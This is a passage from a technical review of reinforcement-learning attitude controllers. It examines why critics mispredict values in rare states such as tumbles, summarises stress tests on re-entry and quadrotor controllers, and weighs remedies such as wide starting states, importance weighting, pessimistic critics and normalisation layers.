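The settings explain at least as much as the surfaces do. SAC used a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of 0.02 seconds, which gave its critic an effective horizon of 2 seconds. The torque limit was 5 N·m and the largest moment of inertia was 3 kg·m², so full torque could turn the vehicle by 3.3 radians about the axis with that inertia within the horizon, compared with 0.01 radians in the main ADHDP study. The SAC critic could therefore learn large differences between good and bad torques. Its buffer had room for a million transitions and training lasted 200,000 steps, so it never had to discard any.

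Liu and colleagues then made SAC fail on purpose. They raised the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.2 and the discount factor to 0.999, cut the buffer to 500 transitions and the batch to 16, replaced the target network almost completely at each update, and ran ten updates per step. The buffer now held only the last 10 seconds of experience, which would be interesting for studying forgetting, but nobody can isolate its effect because so many settings changed at once.

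These settings produced two kinds of failure. In one run, the critic's weights grew almost continuously, and 96.5% of their variance lay along one direction. In the other, the critic's loss spiked at around 30,000 and 100,000 steps but eventually became small. The final surface was smooth, much like that of the successful run, but the vehicle still drifted about one axis, with its torque near the limit for long periods.

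The second failure is the most informative result of the three studies because it shows that a smooth surface and a low critic loss can accompany a useless controller. Liu and colleagues accept this, and recommend their surfaces as a diagnostic aid, not as a test of whether control will succeed. In this run, the weights' path across the plane broke into separate clusters, which they interpret as a sign of abrupt changes in the critic. But part of the abruptness may come from how often the weights were saved. If they were saved every 5,000 steps, as in the successful run, then at ten updates per step neighbouring points would be 50,000 updates apart.

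Even the successful SAC controller provides little evidence about rare states, because it was tested in a 10-second run that started with a slow rotation and a small error of 0.2 radians about each axis. It is unknown whether its critic estimated values accurately for a spacecraft 150° off target, or whether its actor could have returned the spacecraft to the target attitude.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

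The studies lack a measurement of the true value, which the grid test suggested earlier for the pendulum could supply with little computation. An experimenter would run the test with actors and critics saved at several points in training, and would also vary the first torque. After 200 steps, discounting reduces the weight of any later term to 0.00004 or less, so the discounted sum over those steps is very close to the true value for that actor. A grid of 10,000 states would take 2 million simulated steps, four times the maximum length of one of the original training runs.

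The grid should include states that the vehicle never visited in training, along with a count of the training samples near each one. The competing explanations then predict different patterns:

| Explanation of the spike | Pattern of value errors on the grid |
|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | Relative error grows where training samples are sparse, even among states with equal true values |
| Cost scale | Absolute error grows with the true value, but relative error stays level |
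| Termination penalty | Errors cluster within about 20 steps of the limits and disappear in a run without the penalty |
| Unstable critic training | Large errors in common states too, with big changes between saved critics |
| Weak signal from the short horizon | Predictions roughly right near the target, but their slope with respect to torque is wrong |

Several of these explanations could be true together. The actor's failure would also complicate the measurement, because a bad actor changes both the data and the true values. A cleaner test trains only the critic, while a PD controller flies the vehicle from the usual 20° start. Control never fails, so the data contain no large attitude errors. A second critic of the same size trains on flights with the same controller from random attitudes and rotation rates. Both critics then predict the cost of recovering from 150°, and PD flights from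 that angle measure the actual cost. If the second critic is accurate and the first is not, the network can represent the values and the first critic's error comes from missing data. If both are wrong, more varied data would not be enough.

This would show whether the critic generalises poorly, but not whether poor generalisation made the controller fail. To test that, an experimenter could go back to the original program and correct the critic's slope in only some states. Two short simulations per axis, one with slightly more torque and one with slightly less, give the true slope in any state. In one set of runs, the actor would receive true slopes beyond, say, 60° of attitude error and the critic's slopes elsewhere. In another set, this would be reversed. If correcting the slopes at large angles prevents the failure, errors in rare states were causing it. If only the corrections near the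 target help, the failure began in ordinary states and the spike came later.

Liu (2026) proposes different next steps in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning for Post-Capture Control in Space Debris Removal*, the dissertation that combines the three studies. They include a sequence of surfaces, each using the data and targets from its own point in training, and hardware experiments on a free-floating platform. The sequence could help establish whether the critic or the actor changed first. Hardware would add sensor noise and delays, which make true values harder to obtain, so the tests with known answers are better done in simulation first.

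## Simulated stress tests: learned attitude controllers outside their training conditions

The simplest way to find out how a controller behaves outside its training conditions is to test it there. Researchers freeze the trained actor, change the simulated vehicle or its starting state, and compare the result with that of a conventional controller. Fabisch, Laux and colleagues (2026) at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and Airbus ran such tests in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry*. Their controllers worked well under ordinary conditions, unlike the ADHDP spacecraft controllers in the previous section, so the failures elsewhere are more informative.

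### Re-entry with two flaps

The simulated vehicle descends from 93 km to 10 km and slows from 7,378 to about 150 metres per second. It steers by adjusting its orientation. The angle of attack, the pitch of the body relative to the direction of flight, determines lift and drag. The bank angle, the body's roll about that direction, determines which way the lift points. The sideslip angle, by which the nose points left or right of the direction of flight, should stay near zero. Two tail flaps control pitch and roll, and thrusters control yaw.

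The force on a flap is roughly proportional to the dynamic pressure, which rises about a hundredfold on the way down. The conventional controller handles this by gain scheduling, which means it interpolates between gains that its designers chose for 21 points along the flight. It is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which adds a term for accumulated error to PD control.

Fabisch and colleagues compared it with three learned designs. In the pure version, the actor alone commands the flaps and thrusters. The additive hybrid adds the actor's output to the PID command. In the gain-scheduling hybrid, the actor only multiplies twelve of the PID gains by factors between 0.5 and 2, which limits the harm the actor can do.

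They designed the reward to avoid the incentive to end episodes early, which also arises in the ADHDP study. The part of the reward for accurate attitude is always positive:

$$\max\left(0.001,\; e^{-2c}\right), \qquad c=\left(\frac{e_\alpha}{2^\circ}\right)^2+\left(\frac{e_\beta}{10^\circ}\right)^2+\left(\frac{e_\mu}{10^\circ}\right)^2$$

Here $e_\alpha$, $e_\beta$ and $e_\mu$ are the errors in angle of attack, sideslip and bank. The program then subtracts a penalty for using the flaps and thrusters. The attitude reward stops falling once the error in angle of attack reaches 3.7°. Errors of 4° and 15° both give an attitude reward of 0.001, so the critic can learn which is worse only from later rewards.

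An actor-critic method called MR.Q did best of four learning algorithms, each with 10 training runs per design. One reason is that its critic is trained on targets made of three observed rewards followed by a predicted value, which reduces the reliance on bootstrapping. The total reward per flight was 10,492 with three observed rewards, but only 3,184 with one and 4,483 with ten. These comparisons used a single training run each, but the differences are large.

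### Trained on one vehicle, tested on others

In ordinary training, every episode began with the same attitude and vehicle, and only the planned flight path varied. Under these conditions, the pure MR.Q controller earned more total reward than the PID controller. It made fewer large errors in angle of attack, but the PID controller was more often almost exactly on target.

Fabisch and colleagues next varied three things that had been constant in training. They changed the inertia by scaling its principal moments by up to 30% and rotating its axes by up to 30°. They slowed the flaps by reducing the actuator bandwidth, a measure of how quickly a flap follows its command. They also changed the starting attitude by up to 10° in each angle.

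The learned controllers coped better than the PID controller with slow flaps. The PID controller's performance collapsed when the flap bandwidth fell below 14 radians per second, less than half the normal 30, while the pure MR.Q controllers held up at lower bandwidths. The PID controller was more robust to changes in inertia, especially in rotation about the vertical body axis.

The learned controllers performed worst when the starting attitude changed. Even for small changes, Fabisch and colleagues could not assume the controllers would be stable without testing each case. The additive hybrid deteriorated less than the pure controller in most tests, and the gain-scheduling hybrid was almost as reliable as the PID controller.

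They suspect that exploration noise explains the good results with slow flaps, because it trains the actor with flaps that do not follow its commands exactly. But such noise rarely moves a well-controlled vehicle to an unusual attitude at 93 km altitude. The vehicle banks strongly in both directions during the descent, so the angles may be familiar to the actor, but not in combination with very thin air.

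The PID controller started from the same attitudes, so where it succeeded and a learned controller failed, recovery was physically possible. The failure must come from what the learned controller had learned, though the test cannot distinguish errors in the actor from errors in the critic that trained it.

### Randomised dynamics

A common response to such failures is dynamics randomisation. The simulator draws new physical properties for each training episode but doesn't give them to the actor as input, so the actor has to learn one policy that works for all of them. Fabisch and colleagues varied the mass by ±20%, the principal moments of inertia by ±10%, the direction of the inertia axes by up to 10°, and the flap bandwidth between 12 and 30 radians per second. They also varied each starting angle by up to 5°. They tested controllers from three training runs per design on 100 random combinations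 of mass, inertia and bandwidth.

| Measure | Scheduled PID | Additive hybrid | Pure MR.Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights completed | 79% | 93–94% | 98–100% |
| Angle-of-attack error, median | 0.05° | 0.05–0.07° | 0.10–0.12° |
| 90th percentile | 0.46° | 0.23–0.37° | 0.39–0.47° |
| 95th percentile | 0.67° | 0.34–0.56° | 0.55–0.63° |
| 98th percentile | 2.96° | 0.59–0.83° | 0.80–0.86° |
| Sideslip error, median | 0.02° | 0.07–0.11° | 0.09–0.10° |
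| 90th percentile | 0.20° | 0.25–0.39° | 0.45–0.53° |
| 95th percentile | 0.36° | 0.41–0.60° | 0.88–1.06° |
| 98th percentile | 0.57° | 0.65–0.85° | 1.76–2.03° |
| Bank error, median | 0.06° | 0.15–0.17° | 0.23–0.34° |
| 90th percentile | 0.72° | 0.42–0.60° | 0.69–1.31° |
| 95th percentile | 1.43° | 0.59–0.84° | 0.98–1.82° |
| 98th percentile | 2.35° | 0.87–1.19° | 1.49–2.57° |

Both learned designs completed more flights than the PID controller and avoided its largest errors in angle of attack, the angle that matters most for heat and structural loads. They controlled sideslip less well, and the improvement required more control effort. Their median thruster command was between 5 and 8 newtons, compared with 0.3 for the PID controller.

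The comparison somewhat favours the learned controllers, because they trained on the same ranges the test cases were drawn from, while the engineers had designed the PID gains for the standard vehicle. The PID controller is unstable when the flap bandwidth is below 14 radians per second, which happens in about 11% of uniform draws, so slow flaps alone could account for roughly half of its 21 failures. The randomised tests are good evidence of performance within the chosen range of operating conditions but provide no evidence about conditions outside it.

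The ranking of the designs also depends on the range of training conditions. The pure controller completed the most flights inside the trained ranges, but after ordinary training its performance had dropped the most when the starting attitude changed. Fabisch and colleagues prefer the additive hybrid, partly because the vehicle can fall back on the PID controller if something detects unfamiliar conditions in time.

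The experiments also included task scheduling, in which the program chooses the next training case instead of drawing it at random. It picked from 50 fixed cases by one of three rules: the hardest first, the easiest first, or the case with the fastest recent progress. None of these rules clearly beat random draws or taking the cases in turn. Training on the hardest cases first was by far the worst, and the resulting controllers completed no test flights.

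The replay buffers caused part of the problem. Each case had its own buffer, and the program sampled all the buffers equally often, so a case it seldom selected kept supplying old transitions from poor early policies. Fabisch and colleagues attribute instabilities after about 4 million steps to this, and avoided them by stopping training at 5 million. On de Bruin and colleagues' pendulum, old data prevented performance from declining, so the benefit of keeping old data seems to depend on its quality and on how often training uses it.

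### Measures that catch brief failures

The controllers that completed no flights had good error percentiles. In one of the three runs, the 98th percentile of the angle-of-attack error was 0.67°, less than a quarter of the PID controller's. A total reward of 10,500, at no more than 1 per step and 14 steps per second, implies a flight of at least 12.5 minutes. The worst 2% of that time is at least 15 seconds, long enough to lose the vehicle. A brief disaster hardly affects percentiles over time, and the visit-weighted error bounds in the theory of critics have the same weakness.

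Bernini, Bessa and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control*, used stricter measures. They wrote their requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a quantity changes over time. Suppose the commanded rotation rate jumps upwards by $s$ to a new value $q$ and stays there. The actual rate $x$ must then satisfy

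$$\max_{0\le t\le 0.25}(x-q) < 0.10\,s \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{0.25\le t\le 0.5}|x-q| < 0.05\,s$$

with $t$ in seconds after the jump. The first condition limits the overshoot and the second the remaining offset. They also measured the time until $x$ first comes within 5% of its target. Because each condition applies to a maximum, a single spike is enough to violate it. The logic can also return a margin, which tells engineers how close a passing controller came to failing.

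By these measures, only 9 of about 5,000 trained controllers met the specification. Many of the rest had short spikes. Bernini and colleagues traced these to connections in the network that let an error on one axis affect the command for another. A controller trained on the roll axis alone had no spikes.

They then limited one motor to as little as 80% of its power, without retraining. Their best network still reached its target after 94% of the jumps, compared with 97% before, but the largest offset in a test flight, averaged over flights, grew from 2% to 146% of the jump. The better of the two PID controllers reached its target after only 58% of the jumps, but it was a weak baseline, since it had met the offset requirement less than 1% of the time even with healthy motors.

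Networks trained with motor failures did slightly worse under motor failure than networks trained on a healthy vehicle, whereas randomisation helped in the re-entry study. Bernini and colleagues think the healthy-vehicle networks were already robust because their training had started from a very wide range of states.

### Starting upside-down

The re-entry tests mostly change the vehicle. They change its starting attitude by at most 10° per angle, which is far from a tumble. Most tests that start from extreme attitudes use quadrotors, small helicopters with four propellers, which researchers can throw, drop or crash cheaply.

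Hwangbo, Sa and colleagues (2017), in *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller from random positions, orientations and velocities. They found that learning was very slow when the quadrotor was upside-down, because the gradient there was weak and discontinuous. The true value function probably has both properties too, so an accurate critic would not have removed the difficulty. The cost had no term for attitude, so turning upright reduced it only later, through a better position. Near 180°, the shortest rotation back to upright also switches from one direction to the other.

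The quadrotor received the sum of the actor's command and that of a simple PD controller with low gains, which roughly indicated which way to turn. Under the PD controller alone, the quadrotor flew away. This early design is similar to the additive hybrid, but the PD controller was added to help training, not to provide a backup.

In 100 simulated trials from random orientations, the quadrotor touched the ground in 4% with the learned controller and 71% with a conventional predictive controller. The conventional controller was at a disadvantage in this test because it planned with a linear model, which is accurate only near level flight. Hwangbo and colleagues also threw a real quadrotor into the air upside-down at about 5 metres per second. It recovered and flew more steadily than in simulation, perhaps because the simulator left out air drag and gyroscopic effects.

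Recent tests repeat this success under harder conditions. In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the vehicle starts on the ground in any attitude, without a reliable estimate of its speed or position. It reached a stable hover in 95% of 5,000 simulated episodes. The real vehicle recovered in all 10 trials without disturbances, half of them starting upside-down, and in 8 of 10 with wind or extra weight.

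*Multitask Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Attitude Stabilization and Tracking using Graph Policy* (Liu, Vale and colleagues, 2025) trains one actor both to track smoothly and to recover from arbitrary attitudes. The user sets the balance between these goals with a list of reward weights. From a roll of 172°, the same network righted the quadcopter aggressively with one set of reward weights and more gently with another, so a slow recovery may reflect the chosen reward rather than a limit on what the controller can do.

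Fast motion can be as unusual as a large angle. In *RAPTOR* (2025), a pilot accelerated a quadrotor to 4.5 metres per second before switching on the learned controller, which had to adapt to the vehicle and bring it to a hover. In *Autonomous Reasoning for Spacecraft Control* (2026), a language model learned to stop a simulated spacecraft rotating at up to 1 radian per second (57° per second) about its axes, but did not have to reach a target attitude.

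### What a recovery can reveal about the critic

The detumbling controller was trained with group relative policy optimisation, which compares the rewards of several attempts with one another and has no critic. If a controller can learn to recover without a critic, a good recovery does not prove that a critic was accurate.

Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence that the critic matters, since they varied it. In one version, the critic received the true position, velocity and disturbances during training. In another, it received only the noisy sensor readings that the actor gets. Both versions used the same kind of network with memory. The success rate was 89% when the critic received the true state and 7% when it received only the sensor readings. The best version, at 95%, had a simpler critic without memory. The actor's success evidently depends greatly on what the critic can observe,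 but success rates do not show in which states the poorer critic was wrong.

Failures are no easier to interpret, because no controller could recover from some states. Hwangbo and colleagues give the example of a quadrotor that is upside-down and moving downwards at full speed. By a rough calculation, a quadrotor that can turn at 220° per second needs at least 0.41 seconds to get from upside-down to sideways, and until then its propellers cannot push it upwards. Starting from rest, it falls 0.8 metres in that time and reaches 4 metres per second. Even if thrust of twice its weight then acted straight up, it would need another 0.8 metres to stop, so from a height of 1.5 metres it would hit the ground under any controller. Zhao and colleagues' vehicle can take off upside-down only because its propellers can reverse.

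The fault can also lie outside the learned controller. Hermeler, Girardi and colleagues (2026), in *REFLEX*, flew a soft-framed quadrotor into a wall at 5 metres per second. Their learned controller took over on impact, levelled the vehicle without using an estimate of its speed or position, and handed control back to the standard autopilot. The vehicle recovered from 19 of 22 impacts, compared with 1 of 14 with the autopilot alone.

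Hermeler and colleagues could explain the three failures because a motion-capture system had recorded the vehicle's true motion. All three happened after the handback. In two, the autopilot's velocity estimate ended up with the wrong sign, and in one of these the vehicle flew back towards the wall. In the third, the estimate indicated a slight descent while the vehicle climbed at 2.5 metres per second. An investigator who had only the commands and the crash as evidence might well have blamed the learned controller.

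The logs also show that the autopilot alone failed mainly because its estimator rejected correct velocity measurements after the impact. *REFLEX* resets that estimator, so its better performance may be due only partly to learning. Hermeler and colleagues have not yet tested a conventional recovery controller with the same reset. The trials do not cover the most extreme states either. Training included tilts of up to 120°, but the largest tilt measured after an impact was 76°.

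### Tracing a failure to the critic

Before attributing a failure to the critic, an investigator has to rule out other causes. This requires logging both the true and estimated states, and both the commanded and delivered torques. The investigator can then restart the simulator from the state just before the failure. If neither another controller nor a long numerical search finds a way to recover within the actuator limits, the state was already unrecoverable. If the actor recovers when given the true state, the estimator caused the failure.

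The critic is needed only after that, and the researchers must have saved it. The grid test suggested for the spacecraft studies then needs to cover only several actions in one state, the one where the actor made its mistake. With the re-entry study's discount factor of 0.99 and 14 steps per second, about 70 seconds of simulated flight per action are enough. If the critic rates the harmful action best but another action does better in simulation, the actor would have learned the mistake from the critic's error. If the critic ranks the actions correctly and the actor still picks the harmful one, the actor failed to learn the better choice from the critic.

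As in that test, researchers also need networks saved at intervals during training and a count of the training samples from similar states. Here, the count should include only samples with the same vehicle properties. Without the count, researchers could show that the critic was wrong but not that missing data caused the error.

Some errors can be detected without extra simulation. In the re-entry study, no step can earn more than 1, so no true value can exceed $1/(1-0.99)=100$, and any higher prediction is wrong. Fabisch and colleagues mention this limit as a way to monitor training, but they do not compare the critic's predictions with the rewards that followed in the failed flights. That comparison is harder on a real vehicle. The critic in *REFLEX* received the true motion and the simulator's physical settings as inputs, and a motion-capture system can supply only the motion.

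## Trials of remedies: changing the data, the critic or the representation

A designer who has traced a failure to the critic can train it on other states, change how it extrapolates, or change the numbers that describe the vehicle's attitude. Researchers have tried all three remedies, but they usually judge them by average return, the mean total reward per episode. Average return depends mostly on common states, so a remedy can raise it without improving the critic's predictions in rare ones, such as when a satellite is tumbling.

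### Starting episodes in trouble

If simulated training episodes begin at large attitude errors and high rotation rates, the critic trains on the results of actual attempts to recover from those states. Many designers choose a much narrower range of starts. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) describes a shape-changing quadrotor that starts each training episode with almost no rotation and with roll and pitch within 30° of level, a range that covers about 8% of all orientations. Zhao and colleagues instead started their quadrotor at rest in any attitude. The rules for ending an episode also limit the critic's data. Fabisch and colleagues stop a simulated re-entry when the sideslip angle exceeds 20° or the bank angle exceeds 90°, so their critic could not have received data from beyond those limits, whatever the starting attitude.

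Starting from a wide range of states makes learning harder. In *Simultaneous learning of state-to-state minimum-time planning and control* (2025), a quadrotor learned to reach a target from starting positions spread over 40 metres. This range made the task so hard that training had to proceed in four stages of increasing difficulty. A wide range of starting states can also reduce precision near the target, as random states did for de Bruin and colleagues' magnetic device.

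A designer may also pick the wrong difficult states. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes recovery controllers that take over when a learning robot gets into trouble. Their training episodes start with the robot's joints anywhere in all or most of their mechanical range, and the controllers for a simulated runner and a four-legged robot recovered from such starts with high probability. But the robot always started face-up, and a robot that is still learning can also end up face-down. Designers could bring the starting states closer to those that occur during learning by letting half-trained or deliberately disturbed controllers fail, recording the states they reach, and starting later episodes from those states.

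### How much the starting states can matter

Controlled comparisons of narrow and wide starts are rare in attitude control, but Cheng and Weare (2024) made one for much simpler systems in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*. Their main result is that TD learning can need far less data than averaging complete runs, but this depends on where the data start.

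An invented example shows why. Suppose a fault has ten stages, and at each stage it gets worse with probability 0.1 and otherwise clears up. A new fault then passes through all ten stages with probability $10^{-10}$, so simulating complete runs would take tens of billions of them to see this happen a few times. One can instead start 1,000 simulations in each stage and record only the next step. Each of the ten probabilities then has a relative error of about 9.5%. TD learning in effect multiplies them, and the product has a relative error of about 30%. This takes only 10,000 transitions, but they have to be spread over the stages, because only one in a billion faults that start naturally reaches the tenth stage.

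Cheng and Weare tested this on a chain of $n$ states. The system moves only between neighbouring states and tends to stay at either end or in the middle. They estimated the average time until it first reaches an end, and the probability that it reaches the far end before the near one. If the system starts next to the near end, this probability shrinks exponentially as the chain gets longer.

The squared relative error of least-squares TD grew more slowly than $n^3$, where $n$ is the number of states, when the method was given $10n^3$ observed transitions with starting states spread evenly. The theoretical error grew exponentially when the same number of transitions started from states drawn as often as the system naturally visits them. With this second kind of sampling, the method usually produced no estimate at 80 states (about 5 million transitions), because some states never appeared as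 starting points.

This is the best evidence for wide starts, because Cheng and Weare measured the error in every state, including the rarest, and changed only the starting distribution. The evidence is seriously limited, however, because the estimates were stored in a table, so no state's prediction could interfere with another's, and the policy never changed. The least-squares method also solves all the equations at once, whereas ordinary online TD learning makes one small correction after another. Cheng and Weare expect online TD learning to converge very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur. ADHDP, the method in the Delft spacecraft studies, also learns through successive small corrections.

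### Oversampling rare events with importance weights

Some dangerous states result from outside events, such as gusts or collisions, which a simulator can make more frequent. A critic trained on the simulated data would overestimate the effect of these events on the values of ordinary states unless training corrects for their increased frequency. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) gives a method for this correction.

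They assume that from any state $x$, a rare event happens with a known small probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the controller does. The next state then comes from a distribution $g(x' \mid x)$. Otherwise, it comes from the ordinary dynamics $f(x' \mid x,u)$, which never lead into the rare states:

$$p(x' \mid x,u) = (1-\varepsilon)\,f(x' \mid x,u) + \varepsilon\,g(x' \mid x)$$

The simulator replaces $\varepsilon$ with a larger probability $\hat\varepsilon$. Each transition gets an importance weight, the ratio of its true probability to its simulated one:

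$$w = \begin{cases}\varepsilon/\hat\varepsilon & \text{after a rare event}\\[2pt] (1-\varepsilon)/(1-\hat\varepsilon) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The program multiplies the target by this weight before it computes the TD error,

$$\delta = w\left(r + \gamma\,\hat V(x')\right) - \hat V(x)$$

so the average target is the same as in the real system. It also adjusts $\hat\varepsilon$ during training, in proportion to how much the rare events contribute to the value.

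Frank and colleagues first tested the method on random systems with ten ordinary states and one rare state. The rare event had a probability of 0.001 per step and a reward of about 10,000, compared with about 1 for an ordinary step. By a rough calculation, the best probability at which to simulate the rare event is about 0.27, which gives an ordinary step a weight of 1.37 and a rare event a weight of 0.0037. Over 70 runs, the method was more accurate than ordinary TD learning, although it used one transition per step and ordinary TD learning used 2,300.

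The second test was a telecommunications network between ten cities, in which each link failed about once in four years. The network had no spare routes, so any failure cut off some of the traffic. The method raised the failure rate until each link failed about every 54 days. Its value estimate settled quickly, while the estimate from ordinary TD learning fluctuated and took much longer to reach the same value.

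Both tests measured the value of the starting state, which is an ordinary one. They show that oversampling helps a critic account for rare events when it predicts the value of normal operation, but not that the critic predicts well what happens after such an event.

With a critic that has to generalise, the correction removes some of the benefit. Frank and colleagues proved that the version for linear critics converges to the same estimates as ordinary TD learning. The critic from the section on theory, which must assign one number to a common state worth 0 and a rare state worth 100, settles on 0.01 with natural frequencies. If a simulator visits the two states equally often and the weights correct for this, the critic still settles on 0.01, but with less noise. Without the weights, it would settle on 50, which is wrong for both states, and in other systems TD learning can diverge. The solution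 is to give the rare states their own features. Frank and colleagues recommend this for a different reason: it removes the most variable part of the weights.

### States that a good policy makes rare

The assumptions above fail when a large attitude error results from a series of poor torques rather than an outside event. The probability of reaching the state then depends on the actor, falls as the actor improves, and is unknown in advance. The importance weight has to compare the probabilities of all the actions that led to the state. If two policies differ by 10% in the probability they give to each action, the weight can be as large as 13,781 after 100 steps, and a few such samples would dominate the training.

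*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, 2009), a thesis that extends the earlier work, shows how an improving policy can change the problem. This time the program had to design the ten-city network as well as evaluate it. Oversampling the failures gave almost exactly the same learning curve as SARSA, a standard TD method, with slightly less variation. The program first built far too many links and then removed the unnecessary ones. For most of training there were spare routes, so a failed link had hardly any effect on the value, and the program learned little from seeing more failures.

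Frank's negative result does not rule out a benefit for spacecraft. In that network, a good policy made failures harmless but no less frequent, whereas in attitude control a good policy makes large errors infrequent but no less dangerous. A designer could also combine the two methods by raising the rate of collisions or stuck thrusters, with weights to correct for it, and using restarts for the tumbling that follows.

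### Pessimistic critics

Changing the critic is an option when nobody can simulate the missing states well enough. Most research on this addresses critics that overestimate reward in unfamiliar situations, because an actor will then steer towards those situations. The usual remedy is to train several critics and use the lowest prediction, or the highest if they predict costs. Critics that start from different random weights tend to give similar predictions where they have data and different ones elsewhere, so using the worst prediction penalizes unfamiliar situations. *WOMBET* (2026), a method for transferring experience between tasks, uses this approach.

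The method needs extra computation. The version in *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) used 25 critics, even with a normalisation layer to help. The method can also overcorrect. In *PAC-Bayesian Soft Actor-Critic Learning* (2023), Tasdighi, Akgül and colleagues point out that taking the lower of two critics tends to make the estimates too low. They instead use a single critic with random weights and add a penalty if the distribution of those weights moves far from its starting point. They derive the penalty from a bound on the critic's error that holds with high probability.

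This bound, like those in the section on theory, concerns an average over visited states, so it does not rule out a large error in one rare state. Tasdighi and colleagues compared methods on four control tasks by how quickly they learned and how much reward they lost while learning. These measures don't show whether the new method improved predictions for rare states.

Pessimism can also leave a controller with no guidance when it needs to recover. Consider a tumbling satellite and three possible torques. The penalties here are invented:

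| Torque | True cost | Same penalty for all | Worst-case value for all | Penalty for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 30 | 80 | 100 | 55 |
| None | 40 | 90 | 100 | 45 |
| Full, in the wrong direction | 60 | 110 | 100 | 85 |

Adding 50 to every prediction does no harm here, because the differences between the torques stay the same. If the critic instead assigns a worst-case cost of 100 to everything unfamiliar, all three torques look equally bad and the actor has no gradient to follow. A penalty for disagreement can be even worse. If the penalty is 25 for full torques, which are scarce in the data, and 5 for no torque, then applying no torque looks best and the satellite keeps tumbling.

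When a satellite is near its target, a high predicted cost for unfamiliar states helps by discouraging the actor from steering into them. After a collision has pushed the satellite into such states, the actor can no longer avoid them. A designer could add the penalty to the cost of each step spent in unfamiliar states rather than to the critic's prediction. With a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 1 per step adds up to 12.8 over 20 steps and 17.4 over 40, so a quick return to familiar states incurs a smaller total penalty than a slow one. The critic can learn this difference only if it has some data from the unfamiliar states or a model that simulates them.

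A pessimistic controller may also fail to collect the data it lacks. According to *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), policies trained on a fixed dataset with limited coverage can become too conservative and explore poorly when training continues on the real task. This caution is sensible for an actual satellite, but in a simulator it needlessly limits the data collected from rare states.

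### Normalisation layers

In a plain ReLU network, predictions can grow without limit as the input moves away from the data. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) traces diverging predictions to the way an update at one input changes predictions at others. In a small two-layer network, an update at one point changed predictions at the edges of the input range more than predictions near that point. The straight-line critic in the section on small systems had the same fault. If the actor then chooses one of these extreme actions, its inflated value enters the next target and increases the error further.

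Layer normalisation counters this growth. For each input, it subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their spread, so the vector of activations $\psi$ can no longer grow with the input. If the last layer computes $\hat Q = w^{\mathsf T}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\psi)$, then

$$|\hat Q(x,u)| \le \|w\|\,\|\psi(x,u)\|$$

and because $\|\psi\|$ has a fixed limit, so does the prediction. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) demonstrates the effect on a small example, in which an ordinary network extrapolates without bound and a normalised one does not.

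Normalisation limits a critic's predictions, which prevents invented extremes but makes real ones harder to predict. The true cost of a tumble may lie far above anything in the data. In the earlier example of a vehicle that turns about one axis, the critic learned values at angles up to 0.35 radians, and the largest was 0.53. If the limit were twice that, the critic could predict at most 1.06 at 2.8 radians, where the true value is 34. The critic that continued along its tangent predicted 8, which was also wrong but closer.

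The trials measured returns, and their results changed over the years. *CrossQ* (2019) reported that standard normalisation improved results only a little and often made them substantially worse. With layer normalisation, training remained stable even without a target network, but average performance was lower than with one. In *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adding layer normalisation to the critic made training faster and steadier on two simulated robots, with three runs each. Adding it to the actor as well helped further. The 2024 critics learned from fixed data, where extrapolation to unfamiliar actions is a bigger problem. This may explain part of the difference.

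Batch normalisation is riskier. It rescales each unit by its mean and spread over a batch of samples, so each prediction depends on the other samples in the batch. After rescaling, a batch of only tumbles could look much like a batch of quiet flight. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) compared two settings for the step in which the critic evaluates the actor's new actions. Computing the mean and spread from the current batch significantly reduced performance, which the paper attributes to the rescaling hiding how far the new actions had moved from the stored ones. Using values saved from earlier training gave stable learning and beat the critic without normalisation, though it did poorly on a running four-legged robot when the replay buffer was small.

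### Value functions of a fixed form

A designer who knows roughly how cost grows with attitude error can build that shape into the critic. For example, a quadratic critic has only a few coefficients, and data from near the target determine them all. For the vehicle that turns about one axis, this critic would be exact at every angle, because the true value is $4.338\,\theta^2$ everywhere.

That vehicle, however, can turn as fast as its controller commands. If it could turn by at most 0.1 radians per step, nothing would change below 1 radian, where the controller never commands a larger turn. From 2.8 radians, the vehicle would need 18 steps to get down to 1 radian, and the true value would rise from 34.0 to 57.3. The quadratic critic would still predict 34.0, which is 41% too low, and its slope of 24.3 would be less than half the true slope of 53.7. This error is serious, but much smaller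 than that of the tangent critic or of a critic that reverts to its average. A reasonable compromise would be to train a network to learn only the correction to a quadratic, although in states without data the correction is again an extrapolation.

Quadratic value functions work better when a program recomputes them for each manoeuvre. In *Learning and Optimization with 3D Orientations*, Ntagkas, Tsakonas and colleagues (2025) planned turns with a method that fits a quadratic value function around the current trajectory, improves the trajectory and fits again. When the method calculated differences between attitudes as rotations instead of by ordinary subtraction, it converged in fewer than 10 rounds for all 200 random pairs of starting and target attitudes. The quadratic only has to be accurate near the current trajectory, so the method doesn't need a critic that is accurate everywhere,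 but it does need an accurate model of the vehicle and time to compute.

### One attitude, two inputs

Part of a critic's error at large angles can come from the attitude representation. The quaternions $q$ and $-q$ describe the same attitude, but a network treats them as different inputs. If the training data contains mostly one of them, the critic may predict the value well for that one and badly for the other.

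A common fix is to flip the quaternion's sign whenever its first component is negative. This gives every attitude one quaternion but creates a jump at 180°. A turn of 179° about the first axis becomes roughly $(0.009,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0)$, and a turn of 181° becomes $(0.009,\ -1,\ 0,\ 0)$. These attitudes are 2° apart, yet their inputs are almost as far apart as two unit quaternions can be. The jump occurs at the largest attitude errors, where data are scarcest.

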